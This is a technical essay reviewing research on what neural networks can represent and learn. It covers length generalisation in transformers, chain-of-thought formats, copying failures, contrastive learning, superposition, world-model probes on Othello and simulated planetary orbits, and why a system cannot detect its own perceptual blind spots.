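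No algorithm can decide, for every C-RASP program, whether the program accepts any string. A program can check that a string's number of x's plus its number of y's equals its number of z's, so every string it accepts gives a solution to *x* + *y* = *z*. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues showed how to do the same for multiplication and how to combine such equations. As a result, for any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, there is a C-RASP program that accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution in non-negative whole numbers. The answer to Hilbert's tenth problem, proved in 1970, is that no algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution. The proof for C-RASP needs only programs with two levels of counting, where one count depends on another, so it applies even to transformers with two layers.

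This is a worst case over all programs of a given size, and many particular rules need only short training strings. A bound does exist for C-RASP₊, a fragment of the language whose programs can compare counts with fixed numbers but cannot subtract one count from another. They can test for "more than 1,000 a's" but not for "more a's than b's". The fragment matches transformers that use a fixed number of bits throughout, including in attention. For these, training strings of a length exponential in the size of the program are sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary. Real computers also use fixed precision, so this case is more realistic, but exponential lengths quickly exceed those in any practical training set.

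Zetzsche and colleagues used this fragment to explain an apparent counterexample. If PARITY allows only strings with at most 50 a's, a C-RASP program can list the acceptable counts: zero, two, four and so on up to 50. The theorem then predicts length generalisation, but transformers fail at it in experiments. The program must grow as the cap rises, because it lists every even number up to the cap, and Zetzsche and colleagues proved that the number of training examples needed is at most exponential in the program's size. A test for "more than 50 a's" needs only one comparison, and networks learned rules of this kind with near-perfect length generalisation. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because an upper bound does not prove that capped PARITY needs that many examples.

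Larger models are not necessarily better at extending a rule to longer inputs. In a 2021 experiment cited by Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, models with 50 million to 3 billion weights learned to add 15-digit numbers, but none could add 20-digit numbers. Training on 30-digit numbers did lead to success on 60-digit numbers. A perfect score at the trained lengths is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the rule. It also leaves no errors from which the network could detect the problem.

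### Written reasoning as extra computation

So far the network has had to answer in a single pass. With a chain of thought, it can write down the running parity after each letter. For the string "aaba", it would write "odd, even, even, odd". Each new word depends only on the previous word and the next letter, so each pass requires little computation. The number of passes grows with the length of the string, so the fixed number of layers no longer limits the total computation.

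Earlier work proved that a transformer with a chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Many researchers therefore concluded that written reasoning takes transformers beyond TC0. Kraus and colleagues point out that these proofs show only that suitable weights exist, not that a network trained on short chains of thought can stay correct on longer ones.

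In the running parity, for example, the network has to find the 700th letter to write the 700th word. The letters around it probably look like many other parts of the string, so the network has to find its place by position, which is hard to extend beyond the trained lengths. Kraus and colleagues proved that if a C-RASP[Pos] program can produce the whole chain of thought for a yes-or-no problem, then the problem lies in TC0. Written reasoning that generalises to longer inputs in this sense therefore does not go beyond TC0. The result assumes a fixed vocabulary and standard position encodings, and the prediction that training will fail beyond this limit relies on the same idealised learner.

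A different way of writing the steps solves the problem for PARITY, which is in TC0. The network ignores the order of the letters and alternates between "even" and "odd" until it has written one more word than there are a's. For the three a's in "aaba", it writes "even, odd, even, odd" and gives the last word as its answer. Each step requires only the last word and a comparison between two counts, which a C-RASP[Pos] program can handle.

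For harder problems, Kraus and colleagues propose two techniques. One is to give every position in the input its own label, or *signpost token*, which the network can repeat when it needs to refer to that position. The other is to record the old value as well as the new one whenever a value changes. Suppose a light is off at first, and the log contains "off to on", "on to off" and "off to on". Counting gives two changes to "on" and one to "off", so the light is now on. If the log held only the new settings, such as "on, on, off", the network would have to find the last entry, the same difficulty as in the unrestricted plans for the bag of balls. With both techniques and an unlimited supply of signposts, they proved that the idealised learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine on longer inputs. The chain of thought grows only in proportion to the machine's running time and the length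 of its input.

The experiments used transformers with 25 million weights, trained on inputs of up to 30 symbols and tested on up to 60. On PARITY, a naive chain of thought failed at the longer lengths, while the alternating version stayed reliable up to double the training length. For tracking five objects, adding signposts kept performance good up to 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes improved it further. These results come from the three best training runs for each format.

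Similar formats also helped three existing language models, with 7 to 70 billion weights. In one test, the models read code that repeatedly changed some variables, then gave the final values without writing any reasoning. They did much better when comments in the code recorded both the old and new values.

An unlimited supply of signposts is impossible, but a model can only read inputs up to a fixed length, so a large finite supply would be enough. It is harder to decide what to label and which changes to record when a task is less clearly structured than a puzzle. Writing out the reasoning in a better format can make up for a weakness of the architecture, but a person or the training process has to find that format first.

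### What large-scale pretraining changes

Most of these experiments used small networks trained on a single task. Large language models first learn from vast amounts of text (*pretraining*), which might help them handle long inputs better. Veitsman and colleagues tested this with ten tasks that involve finding or copying symbols. Four tasks ask for the symbol to the left or right of the first or last occurrence of a given symbol. In the string "k7m2m5", for example, the first "m" has 7 on its left and 2 on its right, while the last "m" has 2 on its left and 5 on its right. Two more tasks ask for the left or right neighbour of a symbol that occurs only once. The remaining four involve copying a string forwards or backwards, with or without repeated symbols.

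In theory, direction should make no difference, because a C-RASP[Pos] program that finds a symbol's right neighbour needs only a small change to find the left one. Repeated symbols should matter, because no such program can find the last occurrence of a symbol or copy strings with repeats.

The first experiment covered four models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 7 to 70 billion weights, along with versions trained to follow instructions. Each prompt included worked examples, and the test used 1,500 strings at each of five lengths from 10 to 50 symbols, repeated with three random seeds. In the second experiment, Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights, by continuing its training on each task separately. They trained it on examples with lengths of up to 100, then tested it on lengths of 101 to 200.

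| Task | Program exists? | Prompted models, up to 50 symbols | Fine-tuned GPT-2, longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour of a symbol that occurs once | Yes | Fairly good to the right, worse to the left | Perfect |
| Neighbour of the first occurrence | Yes | Poor, and worse to the left | Perfect |
| Neighbour of the last occurrence | No | Poor, and worse to the left | Accuracy drops |
| Copying without repeats | Yes | Good forwards, worse backwards | Perfect |
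| Copying with repeats | No | Nearly perfect forwards, worse backwards | Accuracy drops |

The weakness with leftward and backward tasks appeared in every prompted model, at every length and with every style of prompt. It persisted when the prompt contained only examples, so words such as "left" or "backwards" did not cause it. Fine-tuning largely removed it, which suggests that it came from pretraining rather than the architecture.

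Veitsman and colleagues traced this weakness to particular attention heads, the parallel units in a layer that each compute their own attention weights. *Induction heads* find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token after it, which is useful for continuing ordinary text, while *anti-induction heads* copy the token before it. Disabling the induction heads ruined forward copying but hardly affected backward copying, and disabling the anti-induction heads did the opposite. Fine-tuning on backward copying strengthened the anti-induction heads. Pretraining had apparently left backward copying weak, although the architecture supports copying equally well in both directions.

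Repetition caused a more persistent problem. On all four tasks without a program, the fine-tuned GPT-2 reached zero training error but became less accurate on longer inputs. The network could express and learn a solution for the trained lengths, but that solution did not generalise to longer ones. In forward copying, however, the prompted models were nearly perfect even with repeats.

Longer texts did reveal it. Veitsman and colleagues asked the models to copy about 500 tokens of "Lorem ipsum", the mock Latin that designers use as filler, in which the words had been shuffled and some sentences repeated. The models had copied passages of similar length from recent research papers without mistakes. On the mock Latin they sometimes skipped, replaced or inserted words, and these errors almost always began after a token that was followed by different tokens elsewhere in the text. In one case,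 the word "magnam" should have ended a sentence, but the model continued with "velit", which had followed "magnam" earlier, and then added an extra sentence.

An induction head would make this kind of mistake, since it finds several earlier matches and has to select one. For the Llama models, about 32 of the 72 different tokens in an average paragraph had more than one successor. These tokens probably make up a larger share of the text than 32 in 72, because each must occur at least twice. Some of the concentration of errors would therefore occur by chance, though probably not nearly all of it.

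A more practical test used lists of 10 to 25 changes to a software project, each with a random seven-character code. The Llama models copied the lists almost perfectly in the original order but did worse in reverse. Veitsman and colleagues left the Qwen models out of the comparison because they got at most 10% correct on reversal, even for five changes. For long strings without meaning, such as these codes or DNA sequences, Veitsman and colleagues suggest having the model call a copying program.

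Prompting alone would have given a misleading picture of what the architecture can do. When prompted, the models were poor at finding the neighbour of a symbol's first occurrence, but fine-tuning showed that this task is learnable. They were excellent at copying short strings with repeats, but this did not generalise in GPT-2. However, the fine-tuning test covered only GPT-2, and the Llama and Qwen models date from 2024. The theorem covers absolute position encodings like those in GPT-2, whereas many newer models use rotary encodings, which represent relative distances. In a separate test, Veitsman and colleagues found that small networks with rotary encodings did not fully extend the copying of strings without repeats when trained on it directly, although a program for it exists. The networks succeeded only when the researchers trained them to find one neighbour at a time and applied that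 step repeatedly. It is also unclear how much these limits matter for models trained on very long texts, since few inputs in practice may be longer than those in training.

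## The training objective, and the planetary-orbit experiments

The architecture allows many possible functions, and training selects among them by their *loss*, a number that the training objective assigns to a network's outputs and that is lower for better ones. Two inputs may differ in a way that the encoding preserves and the architecture could detect. If responding to that difference lowers the average loss, training strengthens the response. If responding raises the loss, training tends to remove the response, and if it has no effect on the loss, the objective does not favour preserving the difference. The objective can therefore create a blind spot that neither the encoding nor the architecture required.

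### Images that must match their altered copies

*Contrastive learning* moves the vectors of matching inputs closer together and away from the rest, as CLIP's training did with pictures and their captions. Other systems need no captions because they match a picture with an altered copy of itself. For example, the training program might make two copies of a photograph of a red car, changing the car to orange in one and blue in the other.

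For a copy with vector *q*, a matching copy with vector *k*⁺ and other photographs with vectors *k*⁻, a common loss is

*L* = −log [ exp(*q*·*k*⁺/τ) / ( exp(*q*·*k*⁺/τ) + Σ exp(*q*·*k*⁻/τ) ) ].

The product *q*·*k* measures how similar two vectors are, with a maximum of 1, and the constant τ sets how strongly differences in similarity count. Suppose τ is 1 and there is one other photograph, whose similarity to *q* is 0. If the two copies of the car have identical vectors, the loss is about 0.31. If the vectors also record the paint, and their similarity drops to 0.8 as a result, the loss rises to about 0.37. Recording the paint doesn't help separate the car from other photographs either, because the program chose the new colours at random.

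Designers change the colours because two crops of the same photograph usually share them, so a network could match the crops by colour alone and learn little about shapes. The drawback is that the network later does worse on tasks where colour is evidence, such as telling similar bird species apart.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, measured this loss for rotation. They trained a standard contrastive method, MoCo, on about 125,000 photographs, froze the network, and trained a simple classifier on its output to tell which of four orientations a picture was in. Guessing would score 25%. The classifier scored 61.1% when the altered copies were never rotated and 43.3% when they were. Accuracy at naming the pictured object also fell slightly, from 81.0% to 79.4%. Rotating the copies made orientation much harder to use, but the network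 still kept some information about it, since 43.3% is well above chance.

In one control, they rotated both copies of a picture by the same angle, so that matching copies no longer differed in orientation and the loss no longer penalised recording it. Accuracy recovered only to 45.5%, so part of the decline may come simply from training on rotated pictures, not from the penalty. A network that has seen only upright pictures probably responds unusually to an upside-down one, which would make the rotation easy to detect.

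Their repair gives the network several outputs with separate losses. One output has to stay the same under every alteration, and each of the others has to change with one kind, such as rotation, but stay the same under the rest. The shared layers underneath therefore have to preserve information about each of these kinds. This method reached 65.2% accuracy on orientation. A version with outputs for both colour and rotation identified 44.0% of pictures correctly in a test with 1,010 species, compared with 36.2% for standard MoCo. Part of this gain comes from the extra kinds of alteration, because standard MoCo reached 39.5% when its training also included rotation and changes of texture.

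No single choice of alterations was best for every task. With rotation, Xiao and colleagues' method did better than standard MoCo on objects photographed from unusual angles (34.2% against 29.2%) but worse on pictures with artificial noise, blur and similar damage (42.7% against 48.2%). The designer therefore has to know which differences the later tasks will need. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) makes the same point about networks that learn to recognise concepts such as digits. Contrastive training can stop a network from treating a 3 and a 5 as the same digit, but only if the alterations preserve the meaning. For example, a 6 can be tilted slightly, but half a turn makes it a 9.

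### What next-token prediction needs

Nobody specifies which differences between texts a language model should ignore. The loss for each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Two texts with the same true probabilities for the next token therefore have the same ideal prediction, however much they differ otherwise.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses a small artificial language in which a counter starts on the first of five squares in a row. Each token moves the counter left, moves it right or leaves it in place, and is chosen at random from the moves that keep it on the row. On squares 2, 3 and 4, all three moves are possible, so each has a probability of one third. A network could therefore treat these three squares as the same and still predict the next token as well as possible.

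The difference matters one move later, because a move to the left takes a counter on square 2 to the end of the row, but not a counter on square 4. But a transformer can use the whole list of moves for each prediction, so it doesn't have to carry the square's number forward from one position to the next. The objective rewards keeping track of the square only indirectly, through its effect on later predictions.

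Rare differences also get little weight, because training minimises the average loss. Suppose noticing some distinction would reduce the loss by 2, but only for one token in a million. The average loss would then fall by 0.000002. Using the same weights to reduce the loss by 0.01 on one token in a hundred would lower the average by 0.0001, which is fifty times as much.

### Features that share limited space

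This competition is easiest to study in small networks. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained networks to compress a list of features (properties of the input, such as "contains a dog's ear") into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list. They found that a network can store more features than it has dimensions, which they call *superposition*.

In a simplified case, a network stores two features, each either present (1) or absent (0), in a single number. It can add 1 for the first feature and subtract 1 for the second, then read each feature back with a function that turns negative numbers into zero.

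| Features present | Stored number | First feature, as read back | Second feature, as read back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second only | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network conflates "both" with "neither". If each feature is independently present 10% of the time, both are present in only 1% of cases, and the average squared error is 0.02. Storing only the first feature and always guessing 0.1 for the second gives an average error of 0.09, so sharing is better. If each feature is present half the time, sharing gives an error of 0.5 and storing only the first feature gives 0.25. How often the features occur in the training data thus determines whether the network conflates the two combinations or ignores one feature.

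How much survives also depends on how later layers read the number. In their survey of this research, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note that any linear reading of two features stored in one dimension leaves at least half the variation in each unexplained. But a reading that cuts off negative numbers, as in the table, can recover both features almost perfectly as they become rarer.

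In the experiments by Elhage and colleagues, each feature also had an importance, which multiplied its error in the loss. With five features and two dimensions, the network stored only the two most important features when all were common. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs that pointed in opposite directions, and left out the least important. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. For a version that reads its numbers back linearly, the loss behaves like

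*L* ~ Σ *Iᵢ*(1 − |*Wᵢ*|²)² + Σ *Iⱼ*(*Wⱼ*·*Wᵢ*)²,

where *Iᵢ* is the importance of feature *i* and *Wᵢ* is the vector that represents it. The first sum falls as the network represents more features fully. The second, over all pairs of different features, rises when their vectors overlap. Cutting off negative numbers makes some of this overlap harmless, and that is what lets extra features in. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes the overlap as distortion that a network accepts in return for more capacity.

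A network can drop a feature that is as important and as common as all the others. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained similar networks on 10,000 equally important and equally frequent features, of which about 50 were present at a time. Narrow networks represented some features well and gave others almost no space. Since the features were statistically identical, only chance in training could have decided which ones the network dropped. Wider networks represented every feature. The necessary width grows roughly as *E* log(*n*/*E*), where *n* is the total number of features and *E* the average number present at once. When some features were more frequent than others, networks generally represented the frequent ones first and needed more width to represent the rarest.

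How far this carries over to large language models is less certain. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that language models store many overlapping features and agree quantitatively with its toy model. But Shi and colleagues point out that researchers do not know the true features of a trained network and have to estimate them from its internal numbers. An estimated list may split one feature into several or merge different ones, so it can't reliably show what the network has left out.

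### A probe for inductive bias

Vafa and his co-authors instead tested what a network does when it learns something new. They wanted to know whether accurate prediction leads to a *world model*, an internal account of the states and rules that produce the data. They drew an analogy from the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from geometric patterns such as ellipses, but Isaac Newton's laws explained those patterns and also applied to other problems.

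The method, called an *inductive bias probe*, starts with a world model that the researchers specify. In the five-square language, the state is the counter's square. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end on square 2, so they share a state. The researchers give each square a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network on a small set of labelled sequences. They then look at its predictions for other sequences and repeat this with new random labels. If the network generalises by square, sequences that end on the same square should get the same prediction every time.

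There are two scores. Let φ(*x*) be the state of input *x*, and let *m*(*x*) be the network's prediction after fine-tuning on one of the random datasets.

- R-IB, the inductive bias towards *respecting* state, is the probability that *m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) when φ(*x*) = φ(*x*′).
- D-IB, the inductive bias towards *distinguishing* state, is 1 minus the probability that *m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) when φ(*x*) ≠ φ(*x*′).

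Both scores are necessary because a network that always predicts 0 has a perfect R-IB but makes no distinctions. Two different squares get the same random label half the time, so even a perfect learner would not reach 1 on the second formula. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescaled both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

The probe infers a learner's bias from how it extrapolates from limited data, an idea familiar from the no-free-lunch theorem. A linear probe instead tests whether a simple classifier can recover the state from a network's internal numbers. Several different descriptions of the state may be recoverable, so the classifier's success does not show which of them the network uses.

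In the five-square language, every network's top prediction was a legal move 100% of the time. Yet the transformer scored only 0.483 for R-IB and 0.677 for D-IB. An LSTM, an older design that updates a running summary after each token, scored 0.782 and 0.921. The networks scored well with two squares, but their scores fell as the number of squares rose.

### Othello boards with the same legal moves

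The researchers then applied the probe to Othello, a game in which two players place pieces on an eight-by-eight board. They trained five kinds of network on 20 million games, each written as a list of moves with no picture of the board. Each network's top prediction for the next move was legal at least 99.2% of the time, which seems to require information about where the pieces are.

The probe results suggested something different. The table shows the D-IB scores, where a higher score means the network is better at telling boards apart. "Untrained" networks were trained only on the small labelled datasets, starting from random weights. The last two columns split the pre-trained networks' results by whether the two boards allow the same next moves.

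| Network | Untrained | Pre-trained on games | Different boards, same legal moves | Different boards, different legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 0.990 | 0.797 | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| LSTM | 0.681 | 0.610 | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.843 | 0.624 | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| Mamba | 0.929 | 0.728 | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.896 | 0.694 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

Training on games made all five networks worse at distinguishing boards. Some of this decline is harmless, because an untrained network can get a high D-IB by responding to every sequence differently, even when two sequences lead to the same board. Training improved R-IB in four of the five networks. The transformer is the clearest case of decline without improvement, because its D-IB fell by more than a quarter while its R-IB hardly changed (0.708 to 0.703).

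The last two columns fit the argument about next-token prediction. Every network was more likely to treat two boards alike if they allowed the same next moves, as with squares 2, 3 and 4. In another test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the whole board. The reconstructed boards contained mistakes, but their legal moves often exactly matched those of the real board, so the network had recovered enough of the board to predict the next move.

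However, the transformer scored only 0.625 even on boards with different legal moves, so most of its failure to distinguish boards has some other cause. The overall scores nearly equal those in the last column, presumably because few pairs of different boards share all their legal moves.

The networks had not lost the information permanently. The objective had left them with a preference for grouping boards in a certain way, and more data could partly overcome it. When the transformer was fine-tuned on 500 examples instead of 100, its D-IB rose from 0.624 to 0.853, although its R-IB fell to 0.578. Pre-training also helped on new tasks when there was more data. When the task was to tell which colour had more pieces on the board, the pre-trained transformer was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%.

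### Five formulas for one force

The main experiment used simulated solar systems, each with one to ten planets moving around a sun. Vafa and his co-authors recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals and sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins. The bins covered 100 astronomical units (100 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun), so each bin was about 2 million kilometres wide. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position, using 10 million sequences, or 20 billion tokens.

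On solar systems it had not seen, the model's predictions had an *R*² above 0.9999. *R*² is the share of the variation that predictions account for, so 1 is perfect. Even 100 steps ahead, the model's average squared error was about a thousand times smaller than that of a baseline that repeated the last known position.

For the probe, the state consisted of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together determine how the system will move. The researchers made 100 small datasets in which the correct output was a simple function of this state, and fine-tuned the transformer on each. They compared its extrapolations with those of an "oracle", a simple learner that received the true state. The transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

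They also tested the transformer on the gravitational force between a planet and its sun. Newton's law gives this force as *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. They fine-tuned the transformer to predict the size of the force, then used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran it on five samples of the transformer's predictions, which they called galaxies.

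| Sample | Formula that fitted the transformer's predictions |
|---|---|
| Galaxy 1 | *F* ∝ (sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | *F* ∝ cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | *F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | *F* ∝ cos(cos(exp(*m*₂))) |
| True law | *F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*² |

None of the five formulas contains both masses, and three of them leave out distance. The same search returned Newton's law for all five samples when the researchers ran it on an oracle's predictions, so the search could find the law.

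Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample. The five formulas are good evidence that the predictions followed no simple law of masses and distance. They do not show that the network contained five laws, because one fine-tuned network made all the predictions and symbolic regression returns some formula even when no simple one fits.

The original data also gave the network little chance to learn the planets' masses. A light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same path if they start from the same place at the same speed, because the sun is so much heavier than either, and the simulations left out the pull between planets. In the force test, the researchers partly dealt with this by including two known force values from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. Since the masses don't change within an orbit, the network then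 only had to account for distance. They also trained a new transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each visibly moves the other. The formula for its predictions was *F* ∝ *m*₁/exp(*r*), which is simpler but still wrong.

A smaller test covered three language models from the first half of 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and ten values of the force, and had to predict the remaining values. The prompt described the orbit but didn't identify the values as forces. Most of the predictions were poor, although Newton's law surely appeared many times in the models' training text. This suggests that a model can have a law in its training data and still fail to apply it to unlabelled numbers. The test used only five solar systems and these models are no longer current, so it is weak evidence about today's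 systems.

### How the coordinates reached the network

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) set out to explain and repair the transformer's failure. They changed the encoding of coordinates, the training inputs and how far back attention could reach.

They began with the 7,000 bins. Each bin's vector starts out random, so, as with whole-number tokens in arithmetic, the encoding contains no information that bin 3,500 lies between 3,499 and 3,501. The next-token prediction loss doesn't directly provide this information either. It depends only on the probability of the correct bin, so it penalises a near miss as much as a distant one. The network has to learn which bins are neighbours from the sequences in which they occur.

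To see how well it had done so, they looked for a direction in the original transformer's bin vectors that matched the true coordinate. The best match had an *R*² of about 0.86 for both *x* and *y*. On this map, a circular orbit becomes a fuzzy cloud, with the four quarters roughly in the right places but the points within each quarter badly out of order. The distance *r* depends on both coordinates, so a network with a poor map will have trouble computing a force that depends on *r*. The transformer might have stored a better map in a nonlinear form, which this test would miss. Its accurate predictions suggest it had some workable way of handling positions.

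To find out what produces a good map, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on a simpler problem, a point moving back and forth in a sine wave. They varied the number of training tokens *D* and the number of bins *V*, which is the size of the vocabulary. The results closely fitted

1 − *R*² ≈ 0.52 · *D*^(−1.15) · *V*^(1.33).

The left-hand side is the error of the map. Doubling the number of bins multiplies it by 2^1.33, or about 2.5. Bringing the error back to its original level takes 2^(1.33/1.15), or about 2.2, times as much training data. With 10,000 tokens and 128 bins, the formula gives an error of about 0.008.

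This relationship does not extend to the original transformer. For 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens, it would predict an error of about one in ten million, but the measured error was 0.14. The data were different, and the improvement also slowed in the sine-wave experiments when the researchers used 7,000 bins and up to 100 million tokens. Widening the vectors beyond about eight dimensions helped little. Using fewer bins helped much more, but very wide bins group together positions that a precise prediction has to distinguish.

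The alternative is to drop the bins and give the network the coordinates as continuous numbers, so that nearby positions are similar from the start. The objective then changes too, usually to the squared distance between the predicted and true positions, so smaller errors give a smaller loss.

Vafa and colleagues had tried continuous coordinates and found that bins worked better. Liu and his co-authors explain why. A network that predicts an orbit step by step takes its own earlier predictions as input, so small errors grow until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Bins limit this drift because every prediction has to be one of a fixed set of positions.

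To remedy this, they added random noise to the past positions during training but kept the correct answer exact, so that the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. A moderate amount of noise (a standard deviation of 0.1) worked best. With this tuned noise, continuous coordinates gave more accurate orbits than bins at every data size they tested. Without noise, continuous coordinates could do worse than the best bins when there was a lot of data, as in the original study.

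### A long window and a short one

With these two changes, the network produced accurate orbits but still did not learn Newton's forces. The remaining change was to the *context length*, the number of past positions the network can use. The researchers trained one transformer with a context length of 100 and another with a length of 2. They then used linear probes to look for physical quantities in the networks' internal numbers.

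| Context length | Force (*R*²) | Shape of the ellipse (*R*²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

With a long window, the network can fit an ellipse to the earlier positions and continue along the curve, as Kepler might have done. With only two positions, it has to work out how the planet's motion is changing at that moment. For a short time step Δ*t*, Newton's laws give approximately

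next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δ*t*² × acceleration.

The first two terms give the position the planet would reach if it continued in a straight line at the same speed, and the last adds the effect of the sun's pull. In the units of these experiments, Δ*t* is 0.2 and the acceleration at distance 1 is 1, towards the sun. Suppose a planet on a circular orbit was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0). Moving in a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The pull moves this point by 0.04 towards the sun, to (0.980, 0.199), which agrees with the true position to three decimal places.

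Between these two context lengths, the internal numbers changed gradually from one pattern to the other. The network with the long window also predicted orbits more accurately, so the objective favours the ellipse for predicting these orbits. Liu and colleagues attribute the greater accuracy to robustness, since an error in one position affects a curve fitted to many points less than it affects a step calculated from only two.

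It is unclear how fully this answers the original study. The evidence comes from linear probes, which can succeed even on networks with random weights, as Shi and colleagues note. Liu and his co-authors did not run the inductive bias probe on their repaired networks, so nobody has shown that these would pass the test that the original transformer failed. Their problem was also easier, because each simulation had one planet and one time interval, and the force per unit of mass depended only on the planet's current position. In the original simulations, it also depended on the sun's mass, which varied between systems.

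### Which repairs prediction error could have found

The original transformer made almost no errors to investigate, like the networks that scored perfectly at their trained lengths. Further training on the same objective would have aimed at removing those few errors. The failure appeared only when researchers gave the transformer a different task, which they chose because they knew that a force was involved.

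Two of the repairs did not depend on that knowledge. Continuous coordinates and noisy training inputs are general techniques, and both improved predictions in the later study. An automatic search that compared many designs on fresh orbits could have found them without any physics. But it would have had to try them together, because continuous coordinates without noise had looked like a mistake, so the original team reasonably rejected them.

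The same search would have rejected the third repair, because a context length of 2 made predictions worse. Liu and colleagues chose 2 because they knew that Newton's law of motion is a second-order equation, so two successive positions are enough to determine the next. They also probed for forces and ellipses because they already had both theories. They acknowledge that probing requires knowing what to look for. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own method, which can only test a world model that somebody has specified. They also cite a 2023 experiment in which a network recovered the law of gravity from orbits, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into the architecture.

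A designer who had never heard of Newton might still try a short window, reasoning that the near future depends mostly on the present, but would need a standard other than accuracy on familiar orbits to prefer it. Liu and his co-authors suspect that a force-based model would do better in situations unlike the training data, but they did not test this. A passing star would be a suitable test, because its pull would take the planet off its ellipse without changing the law of force. If the data contain only undisturbed orbits, someone has to think of that test before it can be run.

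## Blind spots: why a system cannot find them alone, and what a second observer adds

In the orbit experiments, outside researchers found what the transformer had missed. Ahmed Mahran argues in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, a single-author preprint from October 2026, that a system's account of itself can never reveal certain gaps. The argument takes only a few lines of mathematics and applies to people as well as neural networks.

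### The partition argument

Suppose an observer who can tell only light from dark is shown four cards, coloured yellow, sky blue, maroon and navy. The yellow and sky-blue cards form one class for this observer, and the maroon and navy cards form another. A division that puts every input in exactly one class is called a *partition*. Every system has a partition in which two inputs share a class if the system cannot tell them apart. Any part of the frame can contribute to this partition, not only the input encoding.

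Let *P*(*s*) be everything about an input *s* that can affect what the system does. Mahran assumes the system computes each response from *P*(*s*) alone, so the response is *g*(*P*(*s*)) for some function *g*. If the system cannot tell *s*₁ from *s*₂, then *P*(*s*₁) = *P*(*s*₂), so *g*(*P*(*s*₁)) = *g*(*P*(*s*₂)) whatever *g* is. This extends the earlier point about lossy encodings to the whole system. A self-report is also a response, so it is the same for both inputs.

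Suppose somebody hands the observer the yellow card and asks, "Are you missing anything?" The observer may answer "no" or "probably", but it would give the same answer for the sky-blue card. Being more honest or intelligent would not help, because honesty and intelligence affect *g*, and the information was already missing from *P*.

The observer may still know that the blind spot exists. They may have read that other people can distinguish yellow from sky blue, just as a vision-language model may have learned from its training text that such models overlook small details. But this knowledge comes from other observers, and the observer cannot use it to tell which card they are holding.

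Someone who sees both colours can find the blind spot by checking the observer's answers. If the task is to name the colour, the observer gives both light cards the same name, so at least one answer is wrong. Random guessing helps only a little. If the observer says "yellow" with probability *p*, they say "sky blue" with probability at most 1 − *p*, so the chance of naming both cards correctly is at most *p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 1/4. If they have to name each card five times, the chance of making no mistakes is at most 4⁻⁵, or about one in a thousand. But the test works only if it includes both members of a conflated pair, and a real system has far too many possible inputs for anyone to try every pair.

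### Two cards side by side

Mahran's result covers inputs that the system receives one at a time. Two cards side by side make a third input, and the partition of single cards does not determine how the observer responds to it. Suppose the observer calls a card "light" if its brightness is above 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. The yellow card, with a brightness of 90, and the sky-blue card, with a brightness of 75, are both "light" when seen separately. But if the observer's eyes also respond to a step in brightness where two surfaces meet, the observer will see an edge between the yellow and sky-blue cards, but not between two yellow cards. The observer can then tell that the yellow and sky-blue cards differ.

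Whether this helps an AI system depends on where it merges the inputs. If a vision-language model encodes two pictures separately, any detail the encoder drops stays lost when the language model compares them. Pasting the pictures together gives the encoder a new input, but may leave fewer pixels for each picture. Either way, somebody has to choose which pictures to compare, because the system will not flag two pictures it conflates as a pair worth checking.

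The proof also assumes that the system carries nothing over from one input to the next. A learner with a memory may notice from its errors that something is wrong, like the learner with the missing fourth bit. But it is not working alone, because the feedback distinguishes the two cards.

### What the argument leaves for language models

Mahran counts every route from input to response as perception, even plain copying. A language model that can repeat its prompt word for word can give a different response to every prompt, so in this sense it conflates none of them, even if it handles them badly in other ways.

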